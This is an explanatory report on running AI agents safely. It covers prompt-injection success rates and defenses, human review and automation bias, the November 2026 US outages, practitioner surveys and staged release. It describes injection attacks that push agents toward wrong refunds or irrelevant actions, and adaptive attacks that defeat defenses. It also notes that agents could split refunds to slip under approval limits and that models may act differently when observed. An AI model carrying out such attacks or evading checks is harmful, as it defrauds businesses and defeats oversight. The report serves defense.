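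### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for the same model can differ by a factor of 70, depending on whether they count attempts or scenarios. In the competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. The scenario rate is higher because many people kept trying and a single success was enough to count. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios.

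Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can send many refund emails for free. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, while it operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have succeeded 98% of the time within 20 attempts, so some targets must have been much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

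Newer models do better on such tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 web browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

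Results from November 2026 suggest that prompt injection is not yet solved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of AI agents that searched for injections and learned from each failure, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. When the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, they succeeded against Argon itself in 34 of 100 scenarios, and against three smaller Gemini models and three open-weight models in 90 to 99.

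These rates are high because the test ran with Google's defenses outside the model switched off, and because the attacks asked for actions that were irrelevant but often harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring booking. A model's tendency to refuse obviously harmful requests does not protect it against harmless ones. The test included no models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

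Attack success depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Within the first 150 attempts, Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios, while the three smaller Gemini models succeeded in none. A model that resists current attackers may therefore fail against stronger ones later, even if nobody changes it.

### Defenses that lower the rate

Input filters look for hostile text and block or remove it before the model reads it. Other defenses change the prompt, for example by marking outside text or repeating the user's request after it. Zhang and colleagues compared several defenses on five models, the newest being GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Their 90 test cases cover office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. The table shows averages over the five models. Task completion was measured without attacks.

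| Defense | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request (Sandwich) | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing suspected injections (DRIFT's filter) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| The same filter plus a plan of permitted calls (full DRIFT) | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Rules for tool calls (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
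| Requiring evidence for each change (ARGUS) | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Tracking where values come from (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

DRIFT's filter had the best balance, cutting successful attacks by more than half without impairing ordinary work. But it was much better at removing demands than false statements. The success rate fell from 15.0% to 2.4% for attacks that demanded a certain outcome, but only from 18.6% to 12.1% for those that misstated a fact, such as the authorized refund amount. The rules for tool calls achieved little because paying a refund is a permitted action, and the attack changes only the amount.

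If the shop received 400 requests a day, the rules for tool calls would leave about 100 cases for employees, and value tracking would leave about 347. The attack rate under value tracking may be low partly because the agents got so little done. Zhang and colleagues wrote the tracking rules for their own test cases, so other rules could give a different result.

Filters and prompts also helped only partly in other tests. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) found that more than 10% of attacks succeeded despite marking outside text or repeating the request, compared with more than 20% without a defense. *ASPI* (2026) tested agents that had to clarify an ambiguous request. In one such condition, attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 27.0% of the time despite an input guard. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found that a detector made successful attacks much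 rarer, but some of the remaining ones stayed hidden from the user. A business therefore can't rely on customers or employees to report these silent failures.

Developers can also train a model to ignore embedded instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) says this training lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini without significantly affecting normal tasks, but it also says no model is completely immune. Safeguards around the model can reduce the rate further. According to VentureBeat, they lowered the success rate of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%.

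A defense that stops a fixed set of attacks can still fail against attackers who adapt to it. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether a tool call stems from the user's request or from outside text, and it stopped nearly all attacks in a standard test with only occasional false alarms. But Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that adaptive attackers could defeat twelve popular defenses. Kurakin and colleagues recount that the attacks' success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%.

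Adding a second model as a guard may also help less than expected, because models share weaknesses and often fail on the same attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model they tested, and tried them on the other models, 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model.

### Guarantees and what they assume

A stronger defense makes certain outcomes impossible even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The shop can do this by keeping the email away from any model that has tools. A model without tools reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Code then checks that the order belongs to the customer, looks up the price, calculates the refund and chooses the next step. Nothing in the email can add an action or set the refund amount.

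This guarantee assumes that the code is correct and that the email's text has no other way to reach a model with tools. A free-text "notes" field on the form or a shared memory would break it. The design also can't detect a customer's lie about a damaged jacket. An employee has to handle requests that don't fit the form, such as a purchase half paid by gift card.

CaMeL applies a similar idea to more flexible agents. It records where every value came from and allows a recipient or an amount into a tool call only if its source is trusted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically, but this is true only of the information flows its rules cover. Zhang and colleagues point out that such systems control which sources may influence an action but don't establish that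 an admitted source is accurate or has authority over the question. If the shop wrongly labels customers' evidence as trusted, the system will admit the false repair rule.

Limits on where information can go protect against data theft. Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's output, for example, because a link can carry data to an attacker's website. The shop could allow replies only to the address on the order. But if the attacker is the customer, the reply still reaches the attacker, so the model that writes it should have access only to that customer's data.

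Ordinary code can also check outgoing text for secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups with more than 20,000 attacks that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check on outgoing text let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works best for secrets the programmer can specify in advance, such as a password. A check that recognizes every private detail about a customer is harder to write.

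Reviewing add-ons lowers the chance of installing a hostile one, but a reviewer can miss a hostile instruction. Fixed versions and digital signatures ensure only that the add-on in use is the one the reviewer approved. They don't cover anything the add-on downloads while it runs, so the shop should treat that text as it would a stranger's email.

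## Studies of human review: missed errors and overload

Many safeguards against accidents and attacks end with a person who has to approve an action or investigate a warning. Engineers knew long before language models that automation makes this job harder. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both tasks:

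- The cases left over are the ones the designers could not solve, so they tend to be the hardest.
- Operators lose skills that they no longer practice, and new operators may never acquire them.
- An operator who has not been running the process doesn't know its current state, and has to work it out during an emergency.
- People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites research that puts the limit at about half an hour, even for motivated observers.

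She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Employees at the refund shop used to learn what a normal refund looks like by handling hundreds of ordinary requests. Now they see only large refunds and cases the agent could not finish, and recent hires have never seen anything else.

Some recent evidence suggests that skills fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterward. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics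 may explain part of the fall.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence themselves. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation even though better evidence is available.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured omission errors among 80 students who did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

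Professionals make commission errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of these ratings were wrong. Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy even among very experienced radiologists, who rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell further, from 80% to 20%.

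Training in AI evidently did not protect doctors from a language model's faulty advice in a 2025 randomized trial. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. One group saw correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, the second group lost about 28 points on each.

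Faulty advice was far more common in these medical experiments than it would be in a workflow that anyone would keep running. The results therefore probably understate how often reviewers miss errors, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors are similarly rare for an employee who has just approved 150 correct refunds. But nobody's health or money depended on the answers in these experiments, and people may check more carefully when something does.

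Human review can work well when reviewers focus on the riskiest cases. MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, compared standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray, with screening in which AI first scored the risk. One radiologist then read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group. The AI-supported group required 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly increased.

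The radiologists in MASAI examined the X-rays directly, but many people who approve an agent's actions don't see the evidence behind them. An employee who sees only "Refund $480, policy checked" has nothing to examine. Wu also had the full text of his assistant's output, and he found most of its silent failures by reading it.

### Why most alarms are false

A company can reduce its reviewers' workload by using a monitor, either ordinary code or another model, to flag suspicious actions. But if bad actions are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

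Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are bad. The monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then raises

0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 9,900 = 90 + 495 = 585 alarms

Only 90 of the 585, or about 15%, are real. Another 10 bad actions go through without an alarm. In general, if b is the share of bad actions, r the share of them that the monitor catches, and f the share of good actions it wrongly flags, then

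share of alarms that are real = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

Improving the agent lowers the share of alarms that are real. If only 0.1% of actions are bad, the same monitor raises about 509 alarms, of which 9 are real. The reviewer has nearly as much work as before but finds a real problem in only about one of every 57 alarms. This is an example of Bainbridge's problem, that a more reliable system gives the person watching it less reason to pay attention.

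Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more bad actions. In the original example, if the monitor wrongly flags 1% of good actions instead of 5%, it raises 189 alarms, and 48% of them are real. If it catches every bad action but still flags 5% of good ones, only 17% of its alarms are real.

At 400 actions a day, the 585 alarms come to about 23 a day, or 70 minutes of work at three minutes each, which one employee can manage. But the employee will also make mistakes. If they recognize 80% of the real alarms, the workflow stops 72 of the 100 bad actions. If boredom reduces this to 50%, it stops 45. A manager who looked only at the employee's accuracy might not notice, because even someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 85% of the time.

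### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Coding agents tend to cause it because many ask before each command or file change.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully should approve 99% of them. Telling whether users read the requests would require knowing how many of the harmful ones they approve, which the overall approval rate doesn't show.

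Changes in users' habits are more informative. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble. This can be a sensible way to work if the user is watching and the agent's mistakes are reversible, but it doesn't protect against a command that deletes a database in nine seconds.

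### A company that doubled its output

Even alert reviewers can fail when they have too much to review. The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can examine before it is merged into the main code.

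He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. This increase includes the effects of company-wide changes, and their more cautious estimate for AI use itself is 1.46 times.

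The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by handing review to software:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
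| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, so these shares understate the change. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company's capacity for careful review hardly changed, and nearly all the additional code did not receive it.

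The study found no visible breakage. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results count against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out a slow decline. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once software approves many of the changes. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were reading the code. Rapid growth also lowers the share of changes that are reversed, because the newest changes have had little time to cause trouble. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had generous budgets and many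 new projects, so they treat its gains as an upper limit for other companies.

Reviewers sometimes read AI-written code carefully. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author, and they drew about 9% more human comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on pull requests from four of the five agents it studied than on human ones. But these pull requests were merged faster on average, possibly because they were narrower in scope.

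Other studies suggest that review depends heavily on who submits the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when contributors were weighted differently, so it may reflect a few prolific people more than the use of AI. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person made with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers' work would normally deserve more scrutiny.

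### The US outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures hit email, air travel, banking and a classified government network in the United States. Many commentators blamed overloaded staff rushing to install security patches for flaws that AI had found. If they were right, these would be the most serious known failures of human review under pressure from AI. The evidence supports that explanation for one of the main outages but is inconclusive for another.

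The number of patches surged. Microsoft's November release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year before, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The October figures were about 1,400 and 170 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*).

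The stated causes of the main outages differ:

| Date | Organization | Stated cause | Link to patches for flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a fix from July | None stated |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A badly installed router | None stated |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Claimed by a senator's office and unnamed sources |
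| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | None stated |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance | Stated by the director of national intelligence |

The link is strongest for the NSA. AI had helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On 21 October, three federal agencies, including the NSA, urged everyone to install the fixes immediately. CBS News reports in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including some at the NSA, had not come back up as expected after patching. The disruption lasted three days, according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

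Haste is a less certain cause of the NSA's failure. The outage came 27 days after the warning, and the agency referred to "scheduled routine maintenance". Clayton connected the outage to the patches, but neither he nor the agency has said how much testing the patches received.

The banking case rests on weaker evidence. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the "banking outages". The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives had told members of Congress the same, but Reuters could not verify this, according to the Cyprus Mail. Outlook India reports in *JPMorgan Chase Outage* that JPMorgan blamed a software bug and that an FBI official traced the disruption to software the bank had released that day. That release could have been a security patch or an ordinary update.

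There may also have been only one banking outage. Forlini lists Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages, but Outlook India reports that other banks said their own systems were working normally or were not directly affected. Their customers had trouble mainly with payments involving Chase. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026), the head of the federal bank regulator called the JPMorgan failure an "isolated incident", though his agency still plans to investigate.

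The aviation failure had a different cause. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that a contractor's technician had failed to install a router in Arkansas on 21 October. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that the fiber-optic line had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded the network with messages, as FedScoop reports in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The contractor, L3Harris, emphasizes an incompatibility between two types of router. Bedford's finding is preliminary, but neither account involves AI or a software patch.

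The FAA case still matters for the design of human checks. The agency had introduced procedures for such changes after a similar outage in 2009, but Bedford said he did not think they had worked, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. A rule that sends the work to another engineer after a second failed attempt might have stopped the technician before he forced the installation.

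Microsoft's outage began with a fix that the company had released gradually from July, seeing no problem for more than three months. In November, three ordinary conditions coincided: some servers were out of service, traffic from Teams had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect then made servers unresponsive and the system automatically shifted their traffic to others. The company's load tests had missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where it was less severe, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) adds that Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes. More reviewers would probably not have helped, because the fault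 appeared only under conditions that the tests did not reproduce.

Some experts think so many failures in one week are too improbable to be a coincidence. One of them, T.J. Marlin of Guardrail Technologies, suspects a shared supplier, update or dependency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. But he doesn't say how many comparable outages happen in an ordinary week, and the argument depends on that number. After the first few failures, journalists also had more reason to report smaller ones, such as the sign-in problems at the hotel chain Marriott. Clayton told Congress there was no indication the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

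Staff cuts are another possible explanation. Several of the affected organizations had cut jobs, which can remove people who know how a system behaves, but according to the Cyprus Mail, there is no evidence that the cuts caused the disruptions. Observer's columnist, who advises technology executives, believes overload contributed to some of the outages but admits he can't say what caused any one of them.

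Even if rushed patches caused every outage, installing them quickly could still have been right. In Forlini's article, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that finding the flaws may have prevented worse failures. Checking whether the patches prevented more harm than the outages caused would require an estimate of the attacks that the patches prevented.

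### Designing a human checkpoint

Fatigue, missing evidence, overload and loss of skill need different remedies:

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for high-impact actions | Too many requests | Small errors pass unseen |
| Evidence beside the request | Reviewers who can't judge what they approve | Takes longer to read |
| Planted errors | Inattention that nobody has measured | Measures only the kinds of error planted |
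| Intake limits | More work than people can test | Useful or urgent work has to wait |
| Practice without the system | Fading skills | Costs working time |

Restricting approval to high-impact actions is the best place to start, because the other measures work poorly if people have too much to read. Checking all 400 of the refund shop's daily requests would take 20 hours at three minutes each. If 21 of them exceed $200, checking only those takes about an hour. The limit should apply to the total for each order, or an agent could avoid it by splitting a $480 refund into three payments of $160. Approval should also cover actions that cost little but can't be undone, such as sending a reply that contains someone's address. Errors below the limit can still add up, so the shop also needs its weekly random audit.

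An approval request should show the facts that would reveal a mistake. For a refund, these are the customer's email, the price, the date of purchase and any earlier compensation, taken directly from the shop's records rather than the agent's summary. Forlini quotes Amit Shah, head of the AI company InstaLILY, on the lack of such information in patch approvals: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." A second approver, such as the peer reviewer Amazon now requires for production access, adds less protection if both people read the same recommendation.

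Reviewers may ignore the evidence they are shown. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people consider a problem before accepting an AI's answer, such as asking for their own decision first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong answers more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. The shop could ask the employee to enter an amount before seeing the agent's, which is practical for 21 cases a day and would make any disagreement obvious.

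Planting errors lets the shop measure how often an employee catches bad requests, which an approval rate can't show. The shop mixes invented bad requests into the queue, blocks them from paying out, and counts how many the employee rejects. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays. A precise estimate requires a fairly large number of planted errors. If an employee catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

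Planted errors also make bad cases less rare, which may keep people more alert, as the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues suggests. The shop should tell employees that the tests exist and use the results to change the workload, not to punish anyone, since people who fear punishment may start rejecting good requests. If the planted errors are all wrong amounts, a good score is weak evidence that employees would notice a refund to the wrong customer.

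Intake limits prevent reviewers from clearing a backlog by approving changes unread. If agents produce changes faster than a team can test them, the team can make agents wait once a certain number of changes are open, add testers, or decide in advance which changes may go through with automatic checks alone. He et al. recommend deciding this openly, setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and tracking which code people no longer read. At the company they studied, the target covered only merged pull requests, so it did not discourage silent approval.

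A security team can't make attackers wait, so it has to limit its work by ranking which flaws to patch first. Of about 100,000 flaws that researchers had published in 2026 by mid-November, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in The Business Times. Patching those first would leave more time to test the rest. The ranking can be wrong, because attackers study new patches to learn what they fix, so a flaw that nobody exploits today may be dangerous next week. Observer's columnist adds that security fixes, existing projects and new AI projects compete for the same testers, and that in most companies no single person is responsible for all three. A limit on any one of them will hold only if somebody has the authority to delay the others.

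Practice keeps people able to take over. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on a simulator where that is too risky. In the shop, each employee could spend half an hour a day deciding ten ordinary requests without seeing the model's answers. These decisions can also serve as labels for measuring the model's accuracy. Employees should also rehearse a day with the agent switched off, because the shop may no longer have enough people to handle 400 requests by hand.

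## Surveys of practitioners: how teams test, release and monitor

Companies rarely publish how they test and supervise their agents, so outsiders learn about this mostly by asking the people who build them. The most detailed survey is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. Their main results cover the 86 responses about agents in regular or pilot use.

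### How teams keep agents under control

Each of the survey's best-known figures rests on a different group of respondents:

| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People check whether the output is correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team uses no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of answers named human evaluation, 52% named a model acting as a grader, and 42% named fixed rules. Respondents could name several methods, so the 74% shows that human checking is common but does not support the paper's statement that 74% of agents depend primarily on it. There were only 31 answers, so even with a perfectly random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 57% and 86%.

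Teams without a benchmark, a set of tasks with known answers, rely on user feedback and A/B tests, in which two versions serve different customers at the same time. Some teams have no benchmark because building one is expensive, and in regulated fields collecting and labelling the cases took months. Others build a different system for every client, so one set of tasks would not fit them all. A team automating insurance approvals learns of some errors only after they cause financial losses or delay care.

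Reliability was the biggest worry. Of 29 respondents, 38% ranked "core technical performance" as their main challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust. Core technical performance also includes speed and computing limits, so the share who meant reliability may be smaller. Teams mostly respond by restricting what the agent can do. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the main sequence of steps in advance, and one lets its agent diagnose outages but leaves the repair to engineers.

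The interviewed teams put correct output ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data. Six teams give their agents read-only access, which prevents deletions but doesn't stop an agent from leaking what it reads. Three teams run their agents in an isolated copy of the system. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but has found that the agent can get around them when tools and documents have conflicting settings.

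Some teams also keep old models running because an upgrade can break a workflow. They have fitted their prompts and tests to one model, and a more capable model may behave differently. Fourteen of the 20 teams don't train models further themselves, partly because they would have to repeat the work after every upgrade.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better models. Their evidence is limited because they did not measure failure rates, and their main results exclude projects that never reached a pilot, which may have had the same short runs and human checks. They also recruited through professional contacts and events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers advise against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

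Later surveys are smaller. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI companies linked to one start-up accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) interviewed 16 people at 12 companies and warns that the interviewees' accounts may not describe practice across a whole organization.

Testing also helps less if a team can't act on the results. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Some had collected many test results but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure, so they didn't know what to fix.

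Interviews like these are good evidence of what engineers struggle with, but much weaker evidence of which remedies work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in its review of earlier interview studies.

### Six kinds of monitoring

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues focuses on what people find hard about monitoring. Its largest workshop, in May 2025, had 157 participants. The report divides monitoring into six categories and lists several unranked problems in most of them. For each category, the table gives the problem that seems most important for automated workflows.

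| Category | What the refund shop would ask | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Are refund decisions still right? | Too few reliable answers to compare with |
| Operations | Do all the services respond in time? | Logs scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | How do customers and employees use the agent's output? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
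| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing the agent? | Models that may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does the workflow follow the law and the shop's contracts? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of customers fare worse? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the research papers, and security a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

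Several obstacles to monitoring have little to do with technology. Participants said that companies may skip monitoring because it is expensive and customers won't pay extra for it. Detailed logs can also expose private data. One participant said it was unclear what an organization should do once a monitor finds something unusual, and others asked who is responsible for fixing it.

### Few monitoring tools have published tests

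*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report tests in live use. Most of the 45 are industry sources, such as vendors' websites. One vendor says that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but wide use is not evidence that the product reduces failures.

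Even a live test may not measure how many failures were prevented. Most of the evaluations measure accuracy, speed or data quality, and few measure the effect on staff or the business. For example, a monitor could detect 95% of wrong refunds but prevent none of them if its alerts arrive after the payments go out.

Naveed and colleagues also found that no source covers monitoring of a whole system. They distinguish five layers, which in the shop would be data preparation, the model's answers, the agent's steps, the servers and the business result. Only eight sources cover four of these layers. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the setting up of monitors and investigating of causes.

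### Testing a new version before release

Suppose the shop wants to switch to a new model and rewrite its prompt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical order for safety-critical systems: offline tests, simulation, an unseen run beside the old system, a small release, and full use only after the team has tested its monitoring and rollback. The shop could adapt this as follows, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any standard.

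| Step | Amount | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| Saved cases | 300 cases, five runs each | The new version makes no severe error and no more wrong decisions than the old one |
| Unseen parallel running | All requests for two weeks | The new version is right more often when the two disagree |
| First release | 5% of requests, until an employee has checked 200 | The employee finds at most 16 wrong decisions and no severe error |
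| Wider release | 25% of requests for two weeks | Errors and complaints are no more frequent than before |
| Full use | All requests | The weekly audit stays within its normal range |

A severe error here means paying more than the price of the order, paying a stranger or revealing another customer's data.

Simulated customers can respond to what the agent writes, which saved cases can't do. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank uses them. A language model plays the customer, and the simulator answers the agent's tool calls with invented results, so no real card or account changes. Nubank tested 29 model configurations of one agent this way, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live A/B test, the share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person was 8.82 percentage points higher with the configuration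 Nubank chose. Customer satisfaction showed no statistically significant change.

To check whether the simulator was realistic, the researchers compared its scores with those from real conversations for four released versions of an agent. The two sets of scores were highly correlated, but with only four versions, even a random ranking would match the real order one time in 24. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

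The live results are good evidence that Nubank found better agents. They are weaker evidence for simulation itself, because the A/B tests didn't compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. The measures also leave out whether the agent's decisions were correct.

Nubank's earlier account, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), points out that a company can raise its satisfaction score by sending hard cases to people. The shop should therefore track satisfaction alongside the share of cases it hands over.

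### Running unseen beside the old process

In shadow mode, the new version receives real requests but its decisions have no effect. The old process still pays refunds and answers customers, while the new version's tools only record the payments and emails it would have sent.

The shop can focus its review on the cases where the two versions disagree. It receives 5,600 requests in two weeks. If the versions disagree on 3% of them, an employee has 168 cases to judge, which takes about eight and a half hours at three minutes each. This comparison misses cases where both versions make the same mistake, so the employee should also check a random sample of the cases where the versions agree.

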